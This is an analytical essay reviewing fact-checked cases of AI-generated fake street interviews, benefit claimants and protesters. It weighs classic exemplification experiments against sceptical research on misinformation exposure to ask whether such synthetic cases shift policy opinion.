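# Can Cheap Synthetic Exemplars Shift Public Opinion on Policy Questions?

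## What synthetic exemplars are and where they have appeared

An exemplar is an individual case that someone, such as a journalist or campaigner, uses to illustrate a wider problem or what people think. News reports often include exemplars, such as a nurse who cannot pay her rent in a story about housing, or a shopper interviewed for a story about immigration. Communication researchers usually contrast exemplars with the base rate, which is the true frequency of something in a population and is normally presented to the public as a statistic.

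A newspaper article about benefit fraud might give the base rate in one sentence, saying that two claims in every hundred are fraudulent, and spend the rest on a man who claimed for a bad back while he ran a roofing firm. The man is real and the details are accurate, but his story doesn't show how many claimants cheat. If the article's readers think fraud is more common than people who saw only the statistic do, the difference is an exemplification effect. This is the change in a judgment from seeing exemplars, such as the man's story, compared with seeing none or seeing only base rates. Experiments going back to the 1970s suggest that such effects are common.

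A synthetic exemplar is an exemplar about a person or event that someone invented with generative AI. It can be text, an image, audio or video. Most so far have been static messages that people read or watch, rather than conversations with a chatbot.

### What an exemplar may change, and how researchers measure it

"Shifting opinion" can mean several things. Perceived prevalence is how common a person believes a problem to be, and the roofer's story bears most directly on this belief. Perceived public opinion is what a person believes other people think about an issue. Vox pops bear most directly on that belief. They are short interviews with ordinary people, usually in the street, that broadcasters show as a sample of public feeling. Policy attitude is how far a person supports or opposes a policy, and it need not follow from either belief. For example, someone can come to believe that fraud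 is rampant and still oppose benefit cuts because honest claimants need the money.

Emily Darlington, a British MP, made a similar distinction in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026). She argued that divisive content distorts both how people feel about their neighbours and "how we think the nation feels about our neighbours".

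Recent persuasion experiments usually ask people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. One point on that scale is a percentage point (pp), so a move from 50 to 53 is an effect of 3 pp. Other studies use different scales, such as seven-point ones, so researchers compare results by dividing each effect by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in the sample. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have an SD of 25, an effect of 0.2 SD is 5 pp.

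Each of these effects is a difference from a control group, the participants who saw something else or nothing at all, so the choice of control matters a lot. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under different policy futures. On support for science funding, the effect was 0.16 SD against a control group that got a vignette (a short scenario), but only 0.10 SD against people who did unrelated writing, which was too small to distinguish from chance in that sample. On satellite cybersecurity, the corresponding effects were 0.54 and 0.67 SD. Because effects can vary this much within one study, researchers also run meta-analyses, which pool many experiments into one average and give the more precise ones more weight.

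### Fake interviews in the street

Vox pops are easy to fake. They are short, nobody expects to recognise the speaker, and a shaky shot of a pavement looks normal.

In Britain, the fact-checking charity Full Fact has identified several synthetic exemplars. Full Fact's *Videos of people giving their views on immigration are AI fakes* (2026), published on 30 June, describes Facebook clips in which members of the public seem to talk about immigration to someone off-screen with a microphone. In one of them, a bus drives through a bollard. Full Fact did not name a maker or give a view count. Full Fact's *Cost of living protest video is AI generated* gives more detail about a clip from May 2026. An aerial shot of a vast protest cuts to a man who complains about energy bills and an immigration system that is "just too open". The caption presented this invented man as evidence of public opinion,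 calling him "just a real man from the crowd" who was "saying what every working family in this country feels every single day". The clip drew more than 3,000 reactions and hundreds of shares, a few days after a real and much-publicised march in London.

Australia has had a longer run of fake vox pops, which fact-checkers at the news agency Australian Associated Press (AAP) followed through 2026. In April, *AI errors reveal fake 'vox pop' interviews* (Atkinson, 2026) described a Facebook page called Land of Oz with dozens of them, in which many of the speakers have nearly the same face with different hair. The clips Atkinson examined were friendly to the government. One man praises the prime minister, and another approves of the ban on social media for children under 16. In June, *Aussie street interviews are AI fakes* (Lee, 2026) examined a page called Aussie Updates, whose managers are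 in Sri Lanka according to Facebook's transparency details. Its invented reporters carry microphones with rough copies of Australian broadcasters' logos. In one clip, which had more than 100,000 views, a man complains that old people are struggling "while we give benefits to people who just arrived". In another, passers-by are asked whether only citizens should vote.

Similar content features invented protesters. Dirga (2026), in *Foreign Facebook page using AI-generated women to stir immigration outrage*, looked at a page called Inside Australia, again with operators in Sri Lanka, where young white women speak against immigration at rallies. Some of the clips passed a million views. The speeches and placards call for the authorities to "stop the boats" and shut migrant hotels, which are current issues in Britain but largely past ones in Australia. Dirga suspects that the AI generator mixed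 up the two countries' debates. Summers, in *AI-generated protesters passed off as real Australians*, found similar clips in September 2026 about benefit fraud, halal meat and sharia law. One woman holds a sign that asks whether to end benefits for asylum seekers. She answers no, because they are vulnerable, but then calls for them to be deported, which suggests that nobody checked the script.

The vox pop with the widest reach in these cases was about the impeachment of Vice President Sara Duterte in the Philippines (a political decision more than a policy, though the mechanism is the same). VERA Files' *Clip of students calling VP Sara impeachment ‘selective justice’ is AI-GENERATED* (2025) traced it to AY GRABE, a Facebook page that openly publishes AI content. On 14 June 2025 the page posted, with an AI label, a street interview in which three young men, supposedly students, all oppose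 the impeachment. Other users reuploaded the video, and within four days their copies had 8.6 million views and 57,100 shares.

### Invented claimants, migrants and arrests

Other clips purport to show the problem itself. The best-documented group concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), or food stamps, which helps about 42 million Americans buy food. In the autumn of 2025, when a government shutdown threatened the November payments, an AI-generated video on TikTok showed a woman in Atlanta telling a television reporter that she received over $2,500 a month in food stamps and sold $2,000 worth of them for $1,200 to $1,500 in cash. Lead Stories' *Video Atlanta lady says she sells $2,500 food stamps for $1,200* (2025) found the original on a channel that openly presents its videos as fiction, and copies on other platforms with no AI disclaimer. The TikTok post alone reached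 nearly 500,000 views, according to AfroTech's *OpenAI's Sora 2 depicts Black woman selling food stamps for cash*.

The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) reports that many commenters treated the interview as real. Hundreds of them vilified the woman as a criminal, some in openly racist terms, and others attacked government assistance programmes. Only the attacks on the programmes bear on policy, and those commenters may well have disliked food stamps already.

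TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints* reports that on 31 October 2025 Fox News Digital used clips of this kind in an article headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown". In one of them, a TikTok mother says "it is the taxpayer's responsibility to take care of my kids". Fox later rewrote the piece as a story about AI videos going viral and added an editor's note. The first version is an example of exemplification in a newsroom, since it used a few invented women to make a claim about "SNAP beneficiaries" as a group.

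The health policy organisation KFF set the clips beside the statistics. KFF's *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients* reported several that gained millions of views within days. They mostly showed Black women who argue with shop staff, steal groceries or boast about living on benefits, and news reports connected them to the "welfare queen" stereotype of the 1980s. KFF's base rate is that more than 98% of recipients were eligible. (That is not quite the right number for the Atlanta clip, since an eligible person can still sell her stamps illegally. KFF does describe SNAP fraud in general as rare.)

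Migrants are the other common subject. Strathspey Herald's *Social media channel of migrant’s journey posts AI-generated videos* describes a TikTok diary from June 2025 in which a man crosses to Britain in a small boat and receives free food, a room and a phone. The top video had about 374,000 views, although the channel had only 1,647 followers. In Full Fact's *Video of ‘asylum seeker’ saying he wants ‘more money and more freedom’* (2026), an invented man complains that Britain is not looking after him properly. The women in AAP's *Australian immigrants revealed to be AI creations* are more defiant, and one says "we spit on your legal paths". These characters seem designed to make viewers dislike migrants.

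It is just as easy to make synthetic exemplars that invite sympathy. *Flood of AI-generated ICE videos risks undermining trust in real footage* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, March 2026) examines invented scenes of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports migrants. In one, children cling to their mother as agents arrest her. The German public broadcaster ZDF used it in a news report, then apologised and recalled a US correspondent. The detection firm TruthScan collected more than 200 other clips from one Instagram account, in which teachers chase ICE agents or New York police arrest the agents on the subway. Some had millions of views. The policy question here is immigration enforcement, and much of the material makes the agents look cruel or ridiculous.

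### Borderline cases

Some material only partly fits the definition of a synthetic exemplar. Full Fact's *Video of migrant saying he wants money, free house and English woman* (2026) concerns a real man in Tunisia to whom somebody attributed invented words. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) found 13 Facebook pages and groups with AI content on whether Britain should produce more of its own oil and gas. At least four had managers in Sri Lanka. The posts gathered at least 64,000 likes. They typically show a crowded petrol station rather than an individual, though one caption refers to what "the silent majority demands".

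The most elaborate borderline case uses real people. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) traced a network of YouTube channels on which seemingly independent citizens criticize Democratic politicians on camera. Several were actors, and a language model had apparently written or helped to write their scripts. Five accounts used the phrase "not a rounding error". The network had over 45 million views and 90,000 comments. Tani linked it to Virelox, the company of Caleb Chan, a recent Chicago graduate. One of the company's advertisements offered hosts $26 a video. A host who had once denounced Donald Trump later appeared on a pro-Trump channel, but Chan denied any connection with that channel.

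Tani concluded that the motive was advertising revenue rather than politics. After YouTube removed 20 channels, Chan confirmed the details of the reporting but presented himself as an ideological opponent of socialists, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026).

### What AI changes

People faked interviews and told exaggerated stories about welfare cheats long before generative AI. The obvious difference now is cost. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* summarises a New York Times investigation in which the co-founder of an AI advertising start-up estimated the price of a post by an invented pro-Trump influencer at $1 to $3. The estimate is rough and comes from someone in the industry, but it is a small fraction of even the $26 for a human reader. The investigation also found at least 304 such accounts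 on TikTok.

The returns can be far larger. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed a man in Pakistan who earned about $1,500 a month from one Facebook page of anti-Muslim material for British audiences. At $1 to $3 a post, one month's income would pay for 500 to 1,500 more posts. The man, a devout Muslim, said his English was too poor to understand what he was posting. The reporters doubted that he could have missed what the pictures showed. But his method didn't require him to read the posts, since he said AI generated everything on the page, including its name.

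The same tools also make exemplars quick to produce. The fictional migrant's diary gained 22 videos on four days of posting, and its author made them without a boat, a camera or a real migrant. An invented claimant can be written to fit the story exactly, while a reporter must find a real one who fits and agrees to talk, and real people tend to add details that undercut the point.

Synthetic exemplars can also be tailored to an audience. *Hate for profit* (2025), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism, mapped 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups run by a commercial network in Sri Lanka. Together they had 1.6 million followers and members, and over 90% of them carried content about migration to Britain. The operator also sold courses on how to pick an audience and write for it with ChatGPT. A few of the pages sometimes posted in favour of immigration, which is more consistent with a commercial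 motive than a political one. Tailoring this cheap is crude, as the British slogans at Australian rallies suggest, but a seller can try many versions and keep the ones people click on.

### Exposure and persuasion

The figures above count views, shares, likes and comments, so they are evidence of exposure, not of changed opinions. A view may last two seconds, a share may be a joke, and the people who write "absolutely right" under a fake pensioner probably already agreed with him. Comments can also be sceptical, as when a user asked under one of the Land of Oz clips how much the prime minister had paid the speaker.

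Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, tried to go beyond counting cases and assess their potential for harm. They took 112 items that Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026, all at least suspected of involving AI, and judged whether each could plausibly lead to a specific harm. They found little or no potential for harm in 66 items, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim. The other 46 did have that potential, and the harms considered included changed political attitudes. But the researchers judged only potential harm and did not measure anyone's attitudes before and after. Measuring that effect requires experiments with a control group, and people interpret the existing experiments in three ways.

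The first view is that synthetic exemplars will move opinion on policy, because single cases outweigh statistics in people's judgments and AI can now produce any number of them. The second is that the effect will be small, because political attitudes barely respond to any one message and most people will ignore or distrust the clips. The third is that AI does persuade, but mainly by supplying facts and arguments, so attention should go to those rather than to invented people.

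## The case that they will move opinion

The argument that synthetic exemplars will move opinion on policy combines old evidence with a new fact. The evidence is a set of experiments that psychologists and communication researchers ran between the 1970s and the 1990s. The new fact is how little it now costs to produce a case. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. People who judge how common or serious a problem is rely on the cases they have come across more than on statistics.
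2. They do so even when someone tells them that a case is unusual.
3. Generative AI lets anyone produce a case that suits their purpose for almost nothing.
4. Anyone who wants to move opinion can therefore supply as many suitable cases as it takes.

The argument also works only if people who come to think a problem is more common or more serious then want a different policy. The classic experiments hardly tested this assumption, though it sounds plausible.

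### Cases against statistics

In an early experiment, Nisbett and Borgida (1975) found that statistics made no difference to how people judged individuals. They told people about a study whose participants heard what seemed to be someone in a nearby room having an epileptic seizure. Some people also learned that most of the participants had never helped, or had helped only after a long delay. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) report in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that this information didn't lower people's estimates of how quickly a particular participant went to help, though it should have. People who had the information were also just as likely as those who didn't to attribute one man's inaction to his personality.

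Later experiments put the statistics and the cases into the same news story. In *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports*, Gibson and Zillmann (1994) gave readers a magazine-style article about carjacking, with general facts and detailed accounts of two incidents. *News Effects*, an encyclopedia article, describes the design. The general facts said that less than 1% of carjackings ended in death, about 4% in crippling injuries, about 20% in minor injuries and about 75% in trivial ones. The carjacking article came in eight versions, which varied in whether they gave percentages or only loose comparisons, and in whether the victims in the two incidents died, suffered crippling injuries, suffered minor ones or came away more or less unharmed. Some readers answered questions straight away and others a week later.

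Readers of the versions with deaths grossly overestimated how often carjackers kill. They also saw carjacking as a more serious national problem than other readers did. Exact percentages corrected these impressions no better than vague wording did. (*News Effects* reports that the misperception grew over the week, but the original paper describes the effect on perceived seriousness as stable.) Readers' ratings of the articles matter a lot for invented cases. Readers found the versions with deaths more upsetting but didn't rate them as significantly less accurate, important or newsworthy than the rest, even though these versions included two killings and carjackers almost never kill.

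The carjacking cases were extreme, but Zillmann, Gibson and colleagues (1996) showed in *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* that ordinary cases can also mislead if they are mixed in the wrong proportions. They used three versions of an article about the minority of American family farmers who were in trouble. The selective version described only failing farms, the representative version described failing and successful farms in their true proportions, and the blended version had a balance of the two. Again, the general information was precise in some articles and imprecise in others, and readers gave their views either soon after reading or one or two weeks later.

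Readers of the selective version gave the least accurate estimates of how many farms were failing, readers of the representative version gave the most accurate, and readers of the blended version fell in between. The precision of the general information made a negligible difference, and the pattern held after the delay. In principle, readers whose text gave the correct figure could have ignored the farmers.

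Brosius and Bathelt (1994) presented people with exemplars that contradicted the base rate, and *News Effects* reports that people followed the exemplars. This research also extends the argument from perceived prevalence to perceived public opinion, and so to vox pops. Scherr, Müller and Fast (2013) cite it for the finding that exemplars outweigh base rates both in people's own opinions and in their sense of what others think. Lefevere, De Swert and Walgrave point out in *Effects of popular exemplars in television news* that a speaker in a news report can have this influence because the format implies that a whole group shares the speaker's view or experience.

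### Telling people that the case is unusual

A caption saying that a case is unusual may not stop people from overreacting to it. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) gave people a vivid story about one woman on welfare, telling some that she was typical of welfare recipients and others that she was atypical. Changing Minds' *Biased sampling* mentions a further group that heard nothing either way. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook summary that describes the woman as someone who abused the system, reports that the story made attitudes to welfare less positive in both the typical and atypical groups.

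This is the most important classic result for the argument because the outcome was an attitude and the subject was welfare. The carjacking experiment supports it indirectly. Someone who reads that fewer than 1% of carjackings are fatal, and then reads about two fatal ones, has enough information to see that those two are unusual.

A single case, such as the roofer who claimed for a bad back, should have little or no effect on a reader's estimate of the benefit fraud rate. Suppose 20 of a sample of 1,000 claims were fraudulent, a rate of 2%. One more randomly chosen claim that turns out to be fraudulent raises the estimate to 21 in 1,001, or about 2.1%. If a journalist picked the claim because it was fraudulent, the estimate should not change at all.

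People seem to be bad at this kind of correction. *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* explains why. Nobody can observe the true rate of fraud or violence directly, so people infer it from samples from the news, acquaintances or memory. These samples tend to be biased, and people can't work out how a sample came about and adjust for it, so the bias carries over into their judgment. On this account, warning people that a case is atypical fails because they still don't know how to undo its influence.

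Outside the laboratory, people often see exemplars with no warning and no usable statistics. Daschmann and Brosius (1999), in *Can a Single Incident Create an Issue?*, studied German television magazine shows and found that exemplars confirming the story's angle were everywhere. They often came with vague generalisations, so viewers had little chance of judging the scale of the issue. The fake vox pops and benefit claimants on social media usually give even less information. A clip of a woman selling food stamps, for example, comes with no figures at all. In this respect, the experiments may understate the problem.

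They do not establish what happens when people learn that a case is invented. An atypical welfare recipient is still a real person, and telling people that a case is unusual is a much weaker warning than telling them it never happened.

### Why a case might outweigh a number

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and these make different predictions about invented cases.

The most familiar mechanism is ease of recall. Someone who wonders how common divorce is in their town may think of divorced acquaintances, and the faster the names come, the more common divorce seems. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. According to *News Effects*, information comes to mind more easily if people have met it often or recently, and if it is novel or vivid. A producer of synthetic exemplars fully controls how vivid and novel they are, and partly controls how often people see them. None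 of these factors depends on whether a case is true, so this mechanism predicts that an invented case will work as well as a real one, provided that people remember it.

In the carjacking and farm experiments, the effects of exemplars lasted over the delay but did not get stronger, as Worrell (2006) notes in *Exemplification of Health Messages in the Media*. This evidence doesn't support a bolder prediction by Dolf Zillmann, the communication researcher behind much of this work. In *Effects of Danger Exemplification on Risk Perception and Protective Behavior* (2020), he predicted that the relative influence of exemplars increases with time, because emotional cases keep coming back to mind after abstract information has faded.

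Judging by resemblance, or the representativeness heuristic, is a different process. Kahneman and Tversky asked people whether a hospital with 15 births a day or one with 45 would have more days on which at least 60% of newborns are boys. Most people said the two would have the same number. Such days are much more common at the small hospital (about 30% of days, against 12% at the large one, if boys and girls are equally likely) because small samples vary more. People compared 60% with the expected 50% and ignored the number of births. Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* likewise found that people predicted whichever outcome best matched their impression of a case, with little or no regard for how common that outcome was.

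If people treat exemplars in the same way, three passers-by will seem to represent the public as long as they look and sound like the public. An invented claimant will seem to represent claimants if she matches the viewer's picture of one. The fake food stamp videos, which echoed the "welfare queen" stereotype, fit this pattern well. But the viewers for whom a clip matches best already believe most of what it implies, so it has less room to change their opinions.

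Of the possible mechanisms, Zillmann and his colleagues studied emotion most directly. For *Effects of Victim Exemplification in Television News on Viewer Perception*, Aust and Zillmann (1996) edited news stories about food poisoning and handgun violence into three versions, with no victims, calm victims or very upset victims. According to *News Effects*, in research of this kind, viewers who saw upset victims of food poisoning rated their own risk from fast food higher than viewers who saw calm victims or none. In a related experiment, a health newscast showed either sanitised or shocking images of skin cancer. Two weeks later, people who had seen the shocking images considered the risk greater and were more committed to using sun lotion.

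AI can make a victim look as upset as the story requires, so this mechanism suits invented victims and arrests better than a fake vox pop in which a man grumbles about energy bills. Viewers may also not feel the intended emotion. *News Effects* describes how people can enjoy the misfortunes of those they dislike, so a crying migrant may please some viewers while others sympathise.

The last mechanism is that exemplars take little effort to process. In Zillmann's account, dangerous incidents command attention and enter memory with little or no further thought. *Exemplification Theory in Health and Risk Messaging* similarly argues that simple, concrete and emotionally arousing depictions are easier to store and retrieve than abstract ones. This would help synthetic exemplars, because people who scroll past a clip in a few seconds won't compare it with a base rate and may not notice visual errors,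 such as a bus passing through a bollard.

If low effort explains the effect, people who care about an issue should be harder to influence. Worrell tested a version of this with messages to college students about anxiety linked to smoking. The messages used extreme or mild cases and more or less useful information, and the students varied in how much they cared about the issue. Worrell expected the weakest effect among students who cared and had useful information, but the effect was clearly present in that group. It also appeared among students who didn't care and had less useful information, but not in the two mixed groups. That pattern is hard to explain with any theory. Worrell also cites work by Daschmann that found exemplification effects regardless of how involved people were.

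A rival explanation relies less on faulty reasoning. In ordinary conversation, people assume that what they are told is relevant, and participants in an experiment may assume the same about a case description. Schwarz and colleagues (1987) gave people a personality description that was useless for the judgment they had to make. People relied on it more when they believed a psychologist had written it than when they believed a computer had drawn the information at random. If this explanation is right, a case gets much of its influence from the apparent judgment of whoever selected it. Copying a broadcaster's microphone should then make a synthetic clip more persuasive, and a clip from a source that nobody credits with any judgment should be much less persuasive.

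### When a case costs almost nothing

None of this is specific to AI. Zillmann and Brosius wrote decades ago that exemplars "give journalism its greatest manipulative power". The work of finding suitable cases was part of what limited that power.

The rarer an outcome is, the more real cases a reporter has to go through to find one. If it occurs in a share *p* of all cases, the reporter will need 1/*p* of them on average. At the rates in the carjacking article, that is one or two carjackings for a trivial injury, about 25 for a crippling one and more than 100 for a death. Then the family has to agree to talk. AI can invent a death as quickly as a minor injury. In Gibson and Zillmann's experiment, deaths were the only outcome that made readers consider carjacking a more serious national problem, so AI saves the most work on the kind of case that moved readers most. At $1 to $3 a post, the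 rough industry estimate for an invented influencer, a hundred such cases would cost no more than $300.

AI also makes it easier to choose who appears in a story. In *Race and Poverty in America*, Gilens describes an experiment by Iyengar and Kinder in which viewers saw a television story about an unemployed person who was either black or white. Among white viewers, 71% of those who saw the story with a white person named unemployment as one of the country's three most important problems, compared with 53% of those who saw the story with a black person. A television station has to pick one person for its report, but someone with a video generator can make both versions and keep the one that gets the stronger reaction.

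The best evidence that skewed cases can shape the beliefs of a whole country comes from Gilens's research. Black people made up 29% of poor Americans but 62% of the poor people pictured in poverty stories in three big news magazines from 1988 to 1992. The median American in a 1991 survey guessed that half of the poor were black. In six western and northern states where the true share was only 1%, people guessed 47%, so they can't have got the idea from their poor neighbours. Public estimates also rose and fell between surveys with the share of black people in the magazines' pictures of the poor. But Gilens has only two pairs of surveys, and accepts that the matching changes don't prove the media caused the beliefs.

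Nobody had to plan that distortion or invent poor people to produce it. This supports the argument by suggesting that a steady supply of unrepresentative cases can shift opinion on a large scale, but it also weakens the claim that AI changes much. People already remember many such cases from ordinary news, and another clip of a benefit cheat adds one more.

The conclusion that a campaigner can supply "as many as it takes" has other gaps. Making clips cheaply doesn't ensure that people watch them, and the hundredth case may add much less than the first. Opponents can also use the same tools, and invented scenes of US immigration arrests compete for attention with invented migrants who mock the law. In the farm experiment, readers who saw both failing and successful farms made more accurate estimates than readers who saw only failures, which suggests that cases from the other side can undo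 part of the effect. The argument is therefore strongest where only one side produces clips.

### How far the experiments reach

Most participants in the classic experiments were university students, and the samples were small. They read magazine articles or watched newscasts because a researcher asked them to. People on social media can scroll past a clip after a second, and they see it among dozens of others. They also have less reason to trust the source than someone reading what looks like a news magazine.

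Many of these experiments used only one or two topics and a few cases, so an effect found with two carjacking stories may depend on something particular to those stories. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, warn that an experiment with too few examples may not test the concept the researcher has in mind. The 106 undergraduates, 72 graduate students and 48 psychology faculty members they tested mostly missed this problem unless it was made fairly obvious. Meta-analyses partly address the problem by averaging over many topics.

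People don't always ignore statistics. Nisbett and colleagues point out that it sounds odd for a grandparent to be baffled that all three grandchildren are boys, because three boys in a row is obviously chance, but reasonable if all nine are boys. People reason better about samples when they can see how the sample came about and what part chance played in it. A street interview seems to show them this, because they imagine a reporter stopping whoever walks past, and that may be why the format is so useful to people who fake it.

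Worrell describes one experiment, by Krupat and colleagues (1997), in which statistics influenced people's choice of car more than an individual case did. The participants found the statistics less interesting than the case but more informative. Zillmann's explanation was that reliable figures can have more influence when they are highly useful for the judgment. That exception may not apply much in politics. A car buyer who ignores the figures may end up with a bad car, while a voter who overestimates benefit fraud is barely affected by the mistake.

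The most serious limit is that the carjacking and farm experiments measured perceptions of a problem, not support for a policy. The political scientist Franklin Gilliam did measure policy attitudes, using an exemplar he had invented. In Nieman Reports' *The 'Welfare Queen' Experiment*, he describes recruiting people at a Los Angeles shopping mall and paying them $15 to watch an 11-minute newscast. It included a story about this exemplar, Rhonda Germaine, a mother who worries that new welfare laws will make it harder to look after her children. Some viewers saw a still picture of a black Rhonda and others saw one of a white Rhonda, which appeared twice for about five seconds. A third group got the story without a picture, and a control group saw no story about welfare.

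Among white viewers, seeing a black Rhonda rather than a white one raised opposition to welfare spending by 5% and the tendency to blame individual failings by 10%. Gilliam concludes that the stereotype leads viewers to oppose welfare spending. But the other comparisons don't fit this conclusion well. Viewers who saw either picture of Rhonda were less opposed to welfare spending than those who got the story without a picture, the reverse of what he had expected. And when he compared everyone who had seen the story with the control group, the story had changed only their views on the roles of men and women, not on welfare.

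## The case that their effect will be small

Researchers who doubt that AI fakes will shift public opinion would have expected Gilliam's welfare story to have little effect compared with no story. They usually write about AI misinformation in general, most often around elections, but their arguments also apply to an invented welfare claimant whom viewers believe is real, because that is misinformation too.

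Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made this case in *Misinformation reloaded?*, within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and Simon and Altay (2025) returned to it in *Don't Panic Yet* with evidence from the 2024 elections. They argue that attention limits misinformation more than supply does, and that the people who consume most of it already agree with it. They say everyone else relies on familiar sources, and that persuasion is hard in any case because people also hear the other side. These claims are separate, and some have much better support than others.

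### Supply and attention

A larger supply of misinformation increases consumption only if people want more than they can already find, and Simon, Altay and Mercier see no sign that they do. False stories are already free and plentiful, many go unnoticed, and the average internet user reads very few. AI makes these stories cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and it doesn't give people more time to read or watch them.

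On their account, demand is also easy to satisfy, because the details of a story matter less than the narrative it supports. Someone who wants to hear that migrants are dangerous can be satisfied by an old photograph with a false caption, or by a true story. Simon and Altay note that far-right politicians use emotional news reports about individual immigrants who committed crimes to support unfounded claims about migrant crime. The exemplars in those reports are real and did not require a video generator.

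Real cases can be so plentiful that they leave little room for invented ones. Suppose a country has a million benefit claimants and 2% of them cheat. That makes 20,000 real cases. Even if only one in a hundred makes a good story, a newspaper would have 200 to print, or nearly four a week for a year.

Suppose an average person sees ten stories about benefit cheats a year, and there are enough real cases to supply all ten. An invented case then replaces a real one, so it adds only the difference between their effects. If a real case raises a reader's estimate of the fraud rate by 3 percentage points and a perfectly scripted one raises it by 3.5, the invented case adds half a percentage point. An experiment that compared the invented case with no case at all would measure the full 3.5 points, so such experiments overstate what AI adds wherever real cases are plentiful.

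The number of fraud stories a viewer sees isn't fixed at ten, though. A gripping new one may displace a football highlight rather than another fraud story, bringing the total to eleven. The supply argument assumes that political clips compete mainly with each other, and nobody in this debate has shown that they do.

### Where real cases run out

The number of real cases is the population times the rate of the problem. If the rate is one in 100,000 instead of 2%, the same million claimants include ten real cases, and if the problem doesn't exist, they include none. No patient has a tracking microchip from a Covid vaccine, so anyone who wants to show such a patient has to invent one. The Facebook page that showed young women at Australian rallies shouting "stop the boats" also had few real cases to use, because the boats had largely stopped.

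Sceptics reply that people have always been able to lie by taking an image out of context or simply asserting something false. That is true, but an assertion isn't an exemplar. If people respond more to cases than to general claims, the ability to show an invented case gives liars a real advantage.

Footage of real cases is also scarce in places where people rarely film, such as prison wings, care homes and private kitchens. Abuse may be common there, but a campaigner who wants to expose or exaggerate it usually has only written testimony. AI can turn that testimony into footage. How much this helps depends on how much more people respond to seeing something than to reading about it, and Simon and Altay doubt that realism matters much. They point out that Photoshop has been available for decades, yet producers of misinformation still mostly use crude fakes because these are good enough. They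 cite the News Literacy Project, which found that about 6% of its examples of misinformation from the 2024 US election involved AI, while tricks of context were by far the most common tactic.

Tailoring an example to several traits quickly uses up the real cases. A campaigner might want a benefit cheat who is a woman (half of the cases), under 30 (a fifth), a recent immigrant (a tenth) and from one particular town (one in 200). If these traits are independent, only one of the 20,000 cases fits, and she probably won't agree to an interview. AI can generate a synthetic example with all four traits the same day.

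It is unclear whether an exemplar chosen to suit its audience would persuade people better than a less suitable one. Simon and Altay cite experiments by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 wrote political messages. The messages were persuasive, but those aimed at particular recipients did no better on average than the untargeted ones. This is decent evidence that elaborate targeting doesn't make written arguments more persuasive, but weaker evidence about exemplars chosen to look local.

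Simon and Altay accept that AI content might have a stronger effect in what researchers call data voids, where few other messages are circulating, though they see no reason why it should have more effect than authentic content even there. This concession could matter a lot for policy questions. National elections generate many messages, but a dispute over a planning rule or a licensing scheme may come close to being a data void, and a single invented victim could be the only case that most people ever see. The experiment with AI-assisted stories about policy futures is consistent with this, since its effects were several times larger on satellite cybersecurity than on science funding, but two topics are weak evidence.

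### Who sees the clips

View counts like those for the fake vox pops are small relative to total views on a large platform. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States in the first quarter of 2023 had 776.3 million views between them. This was 0.04% of all US views of content on the platform, which implies a total of about 1.9 trillion. A clip with a million views, like the most popular ones of invented Australian protesters, would account for roughly one in two million of those views.

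Exposure is also uneven. Budak and colleagues report that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 US election. On YouTube, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020. Viewers of those channels were more likely to have expressed strong racial resentment or hostile sexism beforehand, and many subscribed to the channels or followed links from fringe sites. A fake migrant boasting about free housing can't do much to turn such viewers against immigration.

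The closest precedent for the fake citizens on Facebook is the Russian campaign of 2016, in which staff of the Internet Research Agency posed as ordinary Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times and linked their answers to what had appeared in their feeds. In the last month before the election, these users had an average of about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. That average is misleading, because 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure and the median user got nothing. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents.

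Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on election issues, in polarisation or in voting. Because the study measured positions on issues, it is more relevant to policy opinion than most election research. But the posts were not randomly assigned, and the most exposed 1% of the sample is about 15 people, so we can learn little from the study about the effects of heavy exposure. Eady and colleagues also acknowledge in a summary that the operation may have had other consequences.

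One of their findings fits the sceptical account badly. Most exposure to Russian propaganda came through retweets by ordinary accounts that people followed, and by election day retweets made up 75–80% of that exposure. These users saw the propaganda without looking for it, as people do when a cousin shares a fake street interview on Facebook.

The low percentages are also hard to apply to synthetic exemplars. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that most of this research identifies misinformation by its source, for example by using a list of untrustworthy websites, and that researchers usually can't observe what people see inside mobile apps. Fake vox pops and food stamp confessions are videos in a feed and don't come from a website, so most of these studies would have missed them.

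The choice of denominator also matters, because the 1.9 trillion views include videos of recipes, birthdays and dogs, which are irrelevant to how common people think benefit fraud is. A single clip could be a negligible share of what someone watches this year and still be all they see about food stamps.

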